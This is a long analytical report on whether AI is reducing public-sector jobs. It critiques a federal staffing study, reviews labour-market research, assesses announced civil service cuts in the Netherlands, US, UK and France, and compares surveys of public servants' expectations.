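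The shares of the three groups always add up to 100%, so their changes add up to zero, and so do the three coefficients when the same regression is run on each group. With the full controls, the routine coefficient is −0.198 and the expert one is +0.208, which leaves −0.010 for everyone else. The second regression therefore adds only that the share of police and guards hardly moved with exposure.

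The grouping is odd if it follows the federal categories, because it would then count "administrative" staff as routine workers and "technical" staff as experts. Half of administrative staff have degrees, and they include IT managers and many of the analysts one would expect to be counted as experts. Technical staff include food inspectors and dental assistants, fewer than 15% of whom have a bachelor's degree. A shift from administrative to technical jobs would therefore not necessarily mean a shift from routine to expert work.

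Pieroni and Rossello Roig tried other definitions of an expert. The result is stronger when experts are defined as professionals with at least ten years' service. When they are defined as the top quarter of earners, it reverses, and the expert share falls as exposure rises. They attribute this to managers, who earn a lot and whose work AI does less to improve. That may be right, but exposure here doesn't measure whether AI improved anyone's work. The reversal shows that agencies moving towards occupations with high exposure scores were not moving towards their best-paid people, which is hard to fit with a general shift to expertise.

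### Clerks or manual workers

The routine group combines blue-collar staff and clerks, who have very different scores. Felten's method gives high scores to desk work, whether a clerk or an economist does it, and low scores to physical work. In a hypothetical agency of 100 people, for example, blue-collar staff score −1.0, clerks 1.0 and experts 0.8.

| | Blue-collar | Clerks | Experts | Routine share | Exposure |
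| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Five experts replace five blue-collar workers | 15 | 30 | 55 | 45% | 0.59 |
| Five experts replace five clerks | 20 | 25 | 55 | 45% | 0.49 |

Replacing either manual workers or clerks with experts lowers the routine share by five points. Replacing manual workers raises exposure, which matches the pattern in the regressions, while replacing clerks lowers it slightly, even though this is the change people have in mind when they talk about AI and office jobs. If the experts scored 1.2, above the clerks, replacing clerks would also raise exposure, but only by 0.01, compared with 0.11 for replacing manual workers.

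The published result could therefore come largely from agencies that lost cleaners, mechanics and warehouse staff while hiring people who work at desks. Blue-collar federal jobs were declining anyway, from more than 400,000 in 1975 to just over 200,000 in 1995. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce and the Trump Administration* shows that blue-collar and clerical staff both kept shrinking between 2016 and 2020, while professional and administrative staff rose from 66% to 68% of the workforce. About 2.1 million of the 2.3 million federal employees now do white-collar work, according to PBS News' *Trump has moved to slash the federal government*. The remaining tenth or so have such low scores that they still have a large effect on an agency's average.

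The pattern across agencies fits this reading, though it doesn't prove it. Exposure rose steadily in the Air Force, the Navy and Veterans Affairs, which run aircraft depots, shipyards and hospitals and so employ many manual workers. At the Social Security Administration, the large agency most like the benefits office in the earlier examples, exposure fell and then partly recovered.

In the invented agency, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure would require experts to replace manual workers in about four of every 100 jobs within three months. A department of 200,000 people doesn't change that much in a normal quarter, but a commission with 25 employees does whenever a driver retires and a lawyer joins. The article mentions no weighting by agency size, so tiny agencies may account for much of the variation, along with reorganisations such as the Army's in 2020.

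### How far the checks help

Pieroni and Rossello Roig find that their three main coefficients stay significant when the standard errors allow for agencies being affected by the same events in the same quarter. The staffing results also hold when they replace the original exposure index with Eloundou's, or with a blend of hers and Felten's, and when they remove the part of exposure that varies with the average score of routine occupations.

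These checks make it unlikely that the association is a quirk of one index. They don't separate clerks from manual workers, because Eloundou's language-model ratings also score desk work higher. The direct test would be to rerun the regressions on office staff alone, and none of the checks that the article lists does this.

The article also tests whether changes in exposure are associated with staffing changes in neighbouring quarters. The coefficients for later changes in exposure are close to zero, and the article concludes that this rules out trends already under way. But both sides of the regression measure the same reshuffle of the same staff, so they would move together in the quarter when it happened, whatever caused it. Longer-run data are a better guide to earlier trends. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* puts the professional and administrative share at just under 70%,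 about 11 points higher than in 1998, and most of that rise came before generative AI.

The article is good evidence that the mix of staff changed, but it can't establish whether the clerks and mechanics who left found other work, or whether AI contributed to their leaving. Its summary, that exposed agencies experience "reallocation rather than displacement", therefore goes further than the evidence.

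Extending the series past 2024 would make the results even harder to interpret. Government Executive (2026) found that the 2025 cuts removed the largest percentages of workers from the lower grades of the main federal pay scale, so the routine share has probably fallen for political reasons. It has also become harder to see who lost out, because the government no longer publishes the sex or race of federal workers (Pew Research Center, 2026). The missing data on sex matter because women held 80% of clerical jobs in 2005.

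### Evidence from whole economies

Unlike the federal regressions, studies of whole economies either have direct information on who uses AI or compare workers in more and less exposed jobs. In a 2025 footnote, Ledingham and colleagues listed five studies that found displacement in some countries or settings and two that found none, including one by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard.

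Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks and teachers, about their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly 13 minutes of a British civil servant's day, which is within the range of the Copilot trials. The effects on pay and recorded hours were close to zero, with estimates precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a couple of per cent. According to the summary in Bracha, Hagler and Tang's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 2026 version of the study finds that workers spent less time on some tasks and moved it to new assignments.

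This study is the most directly relevant to public employers, since Danish teachers and many office clerks work for the state or a municipality. Its results on pay and hours are the least informative for these workers, because public pay follows agreed scales and contracts fix most people's hours. Neither would change much even if AI had taken over half the job. The finding about new assignments is more useful, and it matches what Copilot users in Britain said about the time they saved. The study covered chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which could draft a letter but not work through a claim on their own.

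Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026) that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This is a large gap, but the loss is concentrated among people starting their careers, and the paper reports no widespread displacement.

The finding may only partly apply to government. The three researchers' 2025 study of the same question used records from ADP, a payroll company that mostly serves private employers, whereas federal agencies pay their staff through the government's own payroll centres. The study also looked at 22- to 25-year-olds, while clerical staff who joined the federal government in 2005 were 38 on average, according to Elliott's figures. If agencies still recruit at that age, a fall in their clerical hiring would mostly affect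 people outside the study's age group.

"Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) also found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. French civil servants mostly enter by competitive examination and hold a legal status instead of an ordinary employment contract, so figures on permanent contracts probably miss most of them.

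The closest public-sector counterpart is the drop in UK Civil Service job adverts for the kinds of role more exposed to AI. In all three countries the change shows up in recruitment. Each result has other possible explanations, such as higher interest rates for private firms and tighter budgets for government departments. Because these explanations differ, the agreement between the results is some evidence of an AI effect.

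An analyst who looks only at headcount could miss AI's effect on hiring for several years. Suppose a department has 1,000 clerks, 60 leave each year, and it normally hires 60 replacements. If AI leads it to hire 10% fewer, 54 people join, and the department ends the year with 994 clerks. Six people miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, but a 0.6% drop in headcount is too small to notice among ordinary budget fluctuations.

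### What a good test needs

Hunt and Hunt explained in 1986 that they could not properly test whether computers were reducing clerical employment because they had no data on how much equipment offices had or how much work clerks produced. Most studies of government still lack these data. A convincing test would need five kinds of record.

- **The date each office started using the tool**, and how many cases went through it each month. The date of purchase isn't enough, since licences can sit unused.
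- **What staff do**, from time diaries or case logs kept before and after that date.
- **Hiring, departures and transfers as separate figures**, with contractors counted too.
- **The caseload**, so that a fall in claims doesn't look like an effect of the software.
- **Similar offices that don't yet have the tool.**

FedScope has part of the third item. It counts federal employees by agency, occupation and type of appointment, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *A Guide to Federal Workforce Data*. It leaves out contractors, the Postal Service and most of the intelligence agencies, and it doesn't record which offices use AI.

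Finding comparison offices is the hardest part, because managers don't choose at random which offices get AI. An office that can't fill its vacancies has a strong reason to buy AI, and its headcount was already falling. One way around this is to introduce the tool in stages, in an order that nobody involved chose. Say a benefits agency has 40 similar offices of 100 clerks and draws lots to give 20 of them the tool a year before the others. After that year, the first group has lost 7% of its clerical posts and the second 4%. The tool accounts for about three percentage points of the first group's loss, but without the second group, the agency might have attributed all seven to it.

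Separate figures for joiners and leavers would then show whether the three-point difference came from less hiring or more departures, which headcount alone can't show. If nine clerks in every 100 left in both groups, but the offices with the tool hired two replacements and the others hired five, the people who lost out were applicants. If both groups hired five, but 12 left the offices with the tool and nine left the others, staff were quitting or being pushed out, and somebody should ask them why.

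The number of offices also matters. With one office in each group, chance differences in resignations would often come to four posts in 100, more than the effect itself. With 20 offices in each group, they would shrink to about one post in 100. Studying a single town or agency that automates its decisions, as Trelleborg did, can therefore show a lot about how the work changes but very little about how many jobs AI removes.

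A union or a legislator can't run such an experiment, but they can ask for one before the software arrives, because once every office has it, there will be no offices without it to compare against.

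## Judging an announced job cut

Unions and legislators seldom get the chance to ask for comparison offices. They usually learn of a cut as a number in the news. On 26 October 2026, the news in the Netherlands was that Eric van der Burg, the junior minister in charge of civil service reform, wants to cut 25,000 full-time posts from central government by 2035, partly by using AI.

AI causes a job cut if the government would have kept the posts without it. If the government would have cut the posts anyway, usually to save money, AI makes the cut bearable when software takes over some of the departing staff's work; when software takes over none of it, AI is only the stated reason for the cut. In that case the remaining staff take on the work, the public waits longer, or the government drops it.

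One announcement can contain all of these. A tax office might cut data-entry posts because software now reads the documents, in the same year that its parent ministry cuts policy advisers because its budget shrank.

### Five questions about any announced cut

1. **Which tasks will go, and to which systems?** A government that expects software to replace work can say, for example, that a document reader will take over data entry from 400 clerks. If ministers can give only a total for the whole state, they probably started from the total.
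2. **Do the systems work before the posts go?** Software can't have caused a cut that came before it, unless managers were counting on it. HM Revenue & Customs was counting on it when it cut its helpline staff too early.
3. **How did anyone arrive at the saving?** A costed saving starts from hours saved and subtracts the price of the software, the checking and the training.
4. **Do people leave through dismissal, attrition or a hiring freeze?** An employer that dismisses people can choose the posts whose tasks have gone. Attrition and freezes empty whichever posts people happen to leave, so they fit an AI explanation only if the employer then moves staff into the gaps.
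5. **Does the government hire people back, as employees or contractors?** If it does, for the same work, the software didn't take that work over.

A nine-year plan can't pass all of these tests on the first day. AI is improving so quickly that a ministry in 2026 can't name the systems it will use in 2035, but it can name the tasks it has in mind for AI and the systems it will use for the first year or two.

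### What the Dutch plan contains

Central government had a record 160,000 staff at the end of 2025, 41% more than in 2018. Cutting 25,000 would leave 135,000, still about 19% more than in 2018. This would reverse a little over half of the growth since 2018 and return staffing to a level from before chatbots existed. Other reports give 168,000 staff, probably because they count people and not full-time posts. The cut is 16% of the lower figure and 15% of the higher one, so the "one in five" in the headline of *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, on the opinion site Joop, is too high by either count.

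Police, defence and the courts are exempt from the cuts, and according to Stan's *Dutch government jobs* (2026), some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff.

In their letter to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), Dutch ministers promise a simpler, smarter and smaller state, with a multi-year approach to follow within six months. An official note from the Dutch government (2026) on the action agenda that preceded the letter in June lists four lines of work: simplifying policy and rules, improving digital services, making the civil service more productive, and reducing division between ministries.

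The minister, Van der Burg, told a newspaper that the big gain has to come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). Headlines about an "AI-led overhaul" therefore give AI a larger role than he does.

Simplification is probably the best part of the plan. Tom Lash, a journalist who covers government, told NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that the agencies that carry out policy had acquired two and a half times more rules in twenty years, with 88% more exceptions. Every exception adds minutes to a case, so removing some would reduce the hours per case without any software and make the remaining cases easier to automate. Simplification would also make it harder to tell later how much of the saving came from AI.

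The government is specific about many of the measures. Stan lists at least 500 rules scrapped or simplified each year, fewer advisory councils, far fewer policy evaluations than the present 400 or so a year, one desk for every two employees, and standard IT systems. The government is much vaguer about AI, and will set goals and savings plans for it only in the first quarter of 2027.

Van der Burg gave tax returns as his example, telling the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag that digital systems can check many of them, so fewer people need to (*Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?*, 2026). Current AI suits this task, but a tax office doesn't have to cut the jobs. Jasper Graaf, a former tax official, said on NPO Radio 1 that the office did 28,000 investigations ten years ago and now does 8,000, which leaves billions uncollected. Staff freed from checking returns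 could do the investigations that are no longer done, and might bring in more than they cost.

### Whether the systems come first

"First invest, then the government can save," Van der Burg said in an interview with van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*. But under the budget, savings are to reach €900 million in 2027, the year the cabinet will first say what it wants from AI, so hardly any of those savings can come from AI.

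The government already has one system, a chat tool called Vlam that it built as an alternative to commercial products. *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reported in June that officials expected a broad roll-out in the second half of 2026. If all 160,000 staff saved the 26 minutes a day that British users of a similar assistant reported, the total would equal about 9,400 posts. With the cautious figure of 9 minutes, it would equal only 3,200. The time saved would also be scattered across every office. Cutting 25,000 posts through AI would take systems that finish whole tasks, which today's strongest models can do for much of the work in a tax or benefits office. Nine years is long enough to build such systems, but the plan for the first few years looks wrong.

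### Where the €3.5 billion comes from

The coalition parties booked savings before anyone had a plan for tasks. The budget table attached to the coalition agreement of D66, VVD and CDA (*Budgettaire tabel en bijlage coalitieakkoord*) shows an efficiency target rising to €392 million a year and a line for renewing the civil service rising to €1 billion. The cabinet did not appoint an independent commission to examine how the civil service works until June 2026, a step it announced to parliament in *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (2026).

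Dividing €3.5 billion by 25,000 gives €140,000 a post. That is more than an average official costs at today's pay, so some of the saving presumably has to come from buildings, purchasing and outside staff. Attributing the whole €3.5 billion to AI, or even to job cuts, overstates their effect.

### How the posts would go, and whether they would come back

The government could cut 25,000 posts over nine years, or about 2,800 a year, without mass dismissals. If 6% of staff leave annually, the rate in the earlier examples, 9,600 people would leave in the first year, and the government could meet its target by leaving about three in ten of their posts empty. Departures alone wouldn't be enough in the hardest-hit departments. At the same rate, a department that hired nobody for nine years would shrink by 43%, so a 60% cut would also require moving people, paying them to leave or dismissing them.

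In the Dutch government's *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), a letter from earlier in October, ministers also write that a smaller government doesn't mean one with less essential core knowledge. That promise is hard to reconcile with attrition, because people with knowledge that other employers want are often the first to leave.

The Dutch central government has kept hiring despite plans for cuts. An earlier cabinet, working from 2012 figures, expected to lose 12,000 to 18,000 of some 150,000 posts, or 8 to 12%. De Volkskrant, quoted by Joop, estimates that the central government instead grew from 110,000 full-time posts in 2017 to 160,000. The government's *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (2025) dealt with a savings target due to reach €1 billion a year in 2029, and members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked why the civil service had meanwhile grown by 3,934 full-time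 posts in six months.

In May, Van der Burg linked the growth to extra tasks such as the energy transition, compensation schemes and nitrogen pollution (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Van der Burg*, 2026). Unless the cabinet drops some tasks of this size, the government will probably refill the posts to handle new ones, whatever AI does.

Changes in the use of contractors could make a job cut look smaller or larger than it is. The Dutch government reported that the share of outside hires fell from 15.4% at the end of 2024 to 13.1% a year later, and it wants more specialists on permanent contracts. Each contractor who becomes an employee raises the headcount that the cabinet has promised to lower. A ministry under pressure to meet its target could instead move employees onto outside contracts, which would shrink the payroll while the same people did the same work. Counting employees and contractors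 together would give a more accurate measure of progress.

### The argument over starting with a number

Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, told EenVandaag that the government is doing things in the wrong order. He would first ask who joined each department in the past six years, why, and what came of it, and only then debate numbers. He also thinks the minister overrates AI in work that involves direct contact with citizens and businesses.

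Members of parliament made a similar complaint in early November. Mohammed Mohandis of the opposition party PRO called the letter an empty shell with only a number in it. An opposition member asked Arend Kisteman, of Van der Burg's own party, why he trusted this plan after so many failures. Kisteman pointed to the "rock-hard target", according to Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026).

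Kisteman's answer has merit, because a fixed total forces ministries to choose. They seldom volunteer for cuts, and if a review starts by asking departments why they need their staff, the departments will give a reason for nearly all of them. But earlier cabinets also set totals, without listing the work they would stop doing. *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that Mohandis was still asking for that list in a debate at the start of December. He and other members liked the idea of AI lightening officials' workload, provided the public could still reach a person.

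A press article in October estimated that the social affairs ministry will lose 633 people. Two PRO members, Patijn and Bolhuis (2026), asked ministers to confirm or correct that figure in their written questions, *Het artikel 'Het kabinet wil minder ambtenaren'*. Because the figure covers only one ministry, readers can compare it with that ministry's tasks.

Comparing the number of public servants in the Netherlands with the EU average doesn't show whether Dutch ministries have too many staff, so the comparison is best left out of the debate. EenVandaag notes that the Netherlands has 70.9 public servants per thousand inhabitants against an EU average of 94, which makes the state look lean. In a country of 18 million, 70.9 per thousand is nearly 1.3 million people, more than seven times the staff of central government, so the figure must include many people the plan doesn't touch.

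As things stand, the Dutch cut is meant to save money and undo recent growth. AI may make part of the cut manageable. The savings plans due in early 2027 will provide the first real evidence, and they should name tasks, systems and dates.

### The American departures of 2025

The Straits Times calculated that the Dutch cut, scaled up to the United States, would be about 150,000 jobs. That is around half the number of federal employees who left in 2025. The American cut was also far quicker, with a net loss of about 231,000, roughly a tenth of the workforce, in one year.

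AI explains very little of the cut. The government used a hiring freeze, targets and a deferred resignation programme, under which people who agreed to leave stayed on the payroll for some months. None of these measures depended on what a person's tasks were. About one person joined for every three who left. The government didn't have a policy of hiring back, but it also wasn't choosing to cut posts that software had made unnecessary.

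Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the important question is who wasn't replaced, because the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size. In *Why a smaller government isn't automatically better*, Lockwood-Shabat (2026) concludes from earlier rounds that downsizing without a plan is likely to fail. Both are opinion pieces, but they are consistent with the departure figures. Agencies may since have used AI to cover some of the gaps, which would make the cut easier to bear but wouldn't mean that AI caused it.

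### Britain's efficiency plans and two smaller cases

In October 2026 the British Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings. The Straits Times reported that the announcement mentions AI in places without giving a figure. A department that expected AI to save money could have given at least a rough estimate. Ledingham and colleagues had already valued the Civil Service posts that AI could remove at £1.1 billion a year. Even that figure, which is generous in some ways, suggests that most of the £16 billion must come from elsewhere.

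*John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts*, by the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticises the minister's plans and argues that ambitious budget announcements need to be backed up.

The systems also don't seem to be ready everywhere. Guidance from the Environment Department still referred to Google Bard, a name Google dropped almost three years ago. In February 2025 nearly one in ten English health trusts had no electronic patient records, and AI can't read paper records until someone scans them. These are problems of British administration rather than of AI, and money would fix most of them, but the government would have to spend it before it saved anything.

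The Department for Business and Trade went further than the Treasury by describing a particular restructure as "AI-enabled". In July, Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) criticised the restructure as change by stealth and argued that staff should be involved in reform rather than have it imposed on them. The department's own evaluation of Copilot had found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity. That trial tested the software of late 2024, so the department may have better grounds now. If so, it could easily show them by publishing which tasks moved to which system, and when. Until it does, staff have good reason to doubt that AI made the restructure possible.

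Joe Griffin makes a smaller claim for his plan in Scotland. Civil Service World reported that the plan leaves some roles empty when people go, and that he expects AI to take on some internal processes. AI is unlikely to start with leadership posts, since few of their tasks are internal processing, so those losses look like ordinary management cuts. If Griffin's managers leave a clerical post empty and an AI tool then does the work, AI has made it possible to manage without the leaver, and he could show this by recording where the leaver's tasks went.

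### France's refusal

The French government has ruled out any AI that would replace civil servants or make people's dealings with the state less human. But it is giving its AI assistant to all public sector workers, after a trial found modest time savings on writing and summaries, The Straits Times reported. Of the governments discussed here, France most clearly wants AI to change tasks without cutting jobs.

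The promise covers only replacement by AI. A future budget could still remove posts for lack of money, as with the New York law and the American tax agency's past promise to move its clerks. The promise also doesn't require ministers to fill every vacancy. If the assistant saves each official a little time and the finance ministry leaves one vacancy in twenty open, the civil service shrinks even though AI has replaced no one. The figure to watch is how many posts France opens to new entrants each year, compared with how many people retire.

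### The case for a smaller payroll

The best argument for employing fewer officials is that an ageing country needs the staff and money elsewhere, even if the officials are busy. As a population ages, more people need care and pensions, and fewer people work and pay tax. Care takes many workers, and administration can increasingly be done with few, so a country that keeps hiring administrators leaves its hospitals short of both staff and money. Van der Burg told van Trigt that the state is the biggest competitor for workers that other organisations face, and that people will trust government again only if it delivers. Tony Blair argues that AI can help countries afford ageing populations and the rising cost of health and pensions.

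Dutch supporters of job cuts also point to the current state of public services. The Dutch government accepts that productivity in part of the public sector has long been under pressure. A policy paper before the Tweede Kamer cites growing demand for care and digital threats as reasons for a government that gets better without getting bigger, and offers Estonia, Singapore and Norway as proof. Norway may show that a state can be modern and efficient, but it hardly shows that a state has to be small, since around three in ten of its workers are on a public payroll, one of the highest shares in the rich world.

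The argument about workers is right in principle, but the effect is small. The Netherlands has roughly ten million workers, so 25,000 is about 0.25% of them, spread over nine years. Few tax officials will retrain as nurses, but a young person whom a ministry doesn't hire may well work in a hospital instead. The €3.5 billion is under 1% of what the Dutch state spends in a year. It would pay for a lot of care, but not for all the care an ageing population needs.

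Staff shortages also support the other side. Van der Meer lists the prisons, court support and the agency that runs roads and waterways as already short of staff. Cutting an empty post doesn't free anyone to work in a hospital. An office with empty posts has strong reason to buy AI, but much less reason to give up those posts before the AI works.

Unions mostly accept that the population is ageing, but they dispute who bears the risk if the software is late. Britain's Public and Commercial Services Union wants guarantees against compulsory redundancies, and a government confident that it can cut jobs through attrition would lose little by agreeing. Blair's view is harder for unions to accept, because he has called for "not civil-service retraining, but a new cadre of workforce". Under that policy, civil servants could lose their jobs even if their posts were kept.

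Auditors accept staff cuts but question their timing and planning. The National Audit Office wanted HM Revenue & Customs to reduce staff after a new service had shown its benefits, and American auditors found that the US tax agency was redeploying people without knowing how many it would need. Following the auditors' advice costs a finance ministry a year or two of savings. When it was ignored in Britain, taxpayers waited 23 minutes on the phone, and putting the helplines right then cost £51 million.

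### The cases side by side

An entry of "unclear" means that the government concerned still has to show its evidence.

| Case | Tasks and systems named | Systems before cuts | Saving costed | How posts go | Hiring back | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch plan, 2026 to 2035 | Rules and councils, yes; AI plans due early 2027 | No, savings begin in 2027 | A total, with no sum for AI | Attrition could cover most, but not 60% cuts | Earlier cuts reversed; too early for this one | May make part of it bearable |
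| US federal departures, 2025 | No | No | From staffing targets, not hours saved | Freeze, paid resignations, layoffs | One joined for every three who left | A label at most |
| UK Treasury savings, autumn 2026 | AI in passing | Patchy | £16 billion, with no price on AI | Unclear; a union wants no compulsory redundancies | Too early | Mostly a label so far |
| Department for Business and Trade restructure | Unclear | Trial of an older tool found no robust productivity gain | Unclear | Unclear | Too early | Unproven |
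| Scottish Government | Internal processes, in general terms | Unclear | Unclear | Attrition | Too early | May make clerical losses bearable |
| France | An assistant for all staff | Yes, after a trial | No AI job cut to cost | No replacement by AI; vacancies not covered | Not applicable | Changes tasks |

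## What public servants expect, and why

Most public servants expect AI to change their work, but far fewer expect to lose their jobs to it. About three-quarters of British civil servants think change is likely, while in other surveys of public employees roughly one in five worry about their jobs. These answers are useful because staff know their own tasks better than the ministers who announce cuts, though they know much less about future budgets.

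### Who expects change

The UK Civil Service surveys its staff every autumn, and in 2025 it asked about AI for the first time. In the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), 76% of respondents thought it likely that AI would "change how you do your current job in the next five years". The survey received 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, a response rate of 59%.

The 76% is the median of 102 organisations' results, not the share of all civil servants, so a small regulator counts for as much as the Department for Work and Pensions. The results vary widely. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, gives 38% for the Scottish Prison Service and 97% for the Office of the Scottish Charity Regulator. This fits the work the two organisations do, since prison officers spend the day with prisoners and charity regulators spend it with documents.

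The question's wording implies that the job will still exist. A clerk who thinks software will take over her post in 2028 has no good way to answer. She could say change is very likely, or that it is unlikely because there will be no job left to change.

Staff also estimated how much time AI tools had saved them. In the median organisation, 27% said at least an hour a week. The figure was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes AI across government, and 22% at both HM Revenue & Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions, the lowest of the main departments. Those two do a large share of the state's routine casework, so in autumn 2025 AI was saving time mostly for people who write policy papers. Staff at the two departments were probably slower to get the tools, or had tools that didn't help with their cases.

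### Who fears losing the job

In the Alan Turing Institute's March 2025 online survey of public sector workers, 16% of AI users and 23% of non-users were concerned about job security. About three-quarters of the sample used AI, so the overall figure is around 18%. More than 70% were concerned about the security and privacy of AI systems, and more than half about bias. Esnaashari and colleagues compare their result with a 2023 survey in which 16% feared that AI would replace their job. The earlier survey covered only Britain, and fearing replacement is narrower than being concerned about job security, so we can't tell from the two figures whether fear has grown.

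*Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 2,000 American state and local government employees, weighted to match that workforce. Twenty percent were very or extremely concerned that AI "will replace my job function", while 63% were slightly or not at all concerned. Only 6% expected AI to decrease staffing in their own department over the next three years, and 52% expected it to increase staffing.

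At least 14% of the sample were seriously concerned about being replaced but did not expect their department to shrink. Some may think the department will hire people with other skills instead. Others may worry about being replaced even though they think it unlikely. Just over half of the respondents worked in education, so the survey is weaker evidence about tax and benefits offices.

The best evidence that fear is growing comes from American workers in general. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Bracha and colleagues added questions to a nationally representative internet survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Respondents rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as worried. The share who were worried rose from 5% to just over 10%, with increases in nearly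 every industry, age group and level of education.

The results for subgroups are less reliable than the overall figure. The share of respondents with doctorates who were worried rose from 0% in 2024 to 14% in 2025, but a sample of this size probably includes only a few dozen people with doctorates. In education, where most American workers are public employees, 2% were worried about their own job.

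### Why one answer can't stand in for another

Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026) reports what workers expect from AI and how concerned those same workers are. In the 2025 survey, which covered all workers and not only public servants, 41% thought AI could do part of their job and 4% expected it to take over the job completely. A person can expect to be replaced without minding much, so the 4% does not measure fear of replacement, though people sometimes quote it that way. Of the 45% in these two groups, 8% were very concerned and 40% somewhat concerned. About a fifth of all workers therefore think AI could do at least some of their job and are concerned about it, while slightly more think so and are not concerned.

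Small changes in wording move the results a lot. *De toekomst van werk volgens werknemers en werkgevers* (van der Torre, van Dam and Kampert, 2026), a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, used a 2024 survey in which 0.3% of employees thought their kind of work would no longer exist in five years. The difference from 4% partly reflects a year of progress in AI, but a kind of work can also survive after AI has taken over one person's job. At the other extreme, *Half of adults in UK worried about impact of AI on job* (Partridge) reported a poll for Britain's Trades Union Congress in which 51% were concerned about AI's effect on their job. Their biggest worries were job losses or changes to their terms and conditions, which are very different concerns.

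| Source | Who answered | What they were asked | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Civil Service | British civil servants, autumn 2025 | Will AI change how you do your job within five years? | 76% likely |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | Public sector workers in ten countries, March 2025 | Does AI make you concerned about job security? | 16% of users, 23% of non-users |
| Young | US state and local employees, January 2025 | Are you concerned that AI will replace your job function? | 20% very or extremely |
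| Young | The same people | Will AI reduce your department's staff within three years? | 6% yes |
| Bracha and colleagues | US workers, December 2025 | Are you worried that you will lose your job due to AI? | 10% yes |
| Statistics Netherlands | Dutch workers, 2025 | Could AI do your job? | 41% partly, 4% completely |
| van der Torre and colleagues | Dutch employees, 2024 | Will your kind of work still exist in five years? | 0.3% no |

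A union could accurately quote the 20% who fear losing their job, and a minister the 76% who expect their work to change. Two separate surveys can't show how these groups overlap. Suppose 76 people in an office of 100 expect change and 20 fear losing their job. The 20 could all be among the 76, in which case they may be afraid because they have watched the tool at work. They could also all be among the other 24, and expect to do the same work as now until their job is abolished. The manager would need to respond differently in the two cases, and the only way to find out how the groups overlap is to ask the same people both questions.

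### Reasons for expecting to stay

Surveys seldom ask public servants why they expect to keep their jobs. The reasons come mostly from interviews, polls about skills and researchers' own interpretations. Five reasons are common, and each supports a narrower conclusion than "my job is safe".

**The work needs judgment.** Apolitical, an online network for public servants, found that its members consider problem-solving, creativity and communication hard for AI to replace. According to Civil Service World's *AI curiosity and climate change*, 35% named leadership and people skills as the most important attribute for a career in government, and 12% named confidence with digital tools and AI. Apolitical's *What's top of mind for public servants in 2026* (2026) draws on polls and interviews within the network, so these are the views of people who chose to join it.

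Difficult cases require judgment, so people will probably stay involved in them, though not necessarily as many people as now. In the caseworker's week described earlier, AI could already do 6 of the 16 hours of non-routine work. Graduates seem to be aware that AI can do some of this work. Statistics Netherlands found that people with a higher professional or university education were more likely than average to think that AI could do their job.

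**Someone has to answer for the decision.** In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), four healthcare workers expected their jobs to be secure because doctors would still be responsible for patients. Benefits staff can make the same argument wherever the law requires a public employee to decide. But such a law doesn't guarantee that many people will be needed to make the decisions. In the example office, the law requires a half-hour interview for every claim, and this kept only 25 of the 100 posts.

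**Public employees are hard to dismiss.** Another interviewee in the same study expected a government contract to protect their own position, but thought there would be job losses more widely. In the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Employee Census 2026* (2026), which had 149,668 responses and a response rate of 80%, 82% of respondents were satisfied with the stability and security of their job. The question was general and, as worded in the *2025 APS Employee Census data dictionary*, did not mention AI: "I am satisfied with the stability and security of my job".

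Tenure is the strongest of the five reasons for current employees to expect to keep their jobs, but the weakest reason to expect the jobs themselves to last, because the employer can leave a post empty when its holder retires. The protection also depends on the government in power, as American federal staff found in 2025.

**There is more work than staff can do.** This may be why so many American state and local employees expect AI to add staff. Young suggests they are optimistic because hiring had recovered after the pandemic and because new technology often brings new demands. Unmet demand protects jobs in a tax office with thousands of investigations it never starts. In an office that only has a backlog, the protection lasts until the backlog is cleared, which took 30 weeks in the example office. In both cases, the jobs also depend on continued funding.

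**Earlier technology didn't eliminate the job.** Van der Torre and colleagues found that Dutch employees were no more likely to report changes at work in 2024 than in 2016, even though over a third report a change of technology each year. Employees in public administration reported the most change after those in finance and IT. Just over 60% of all employees expected to be doing the same kind of work in five years, and the researchers think it plausible that people base this expectation on their present experience.

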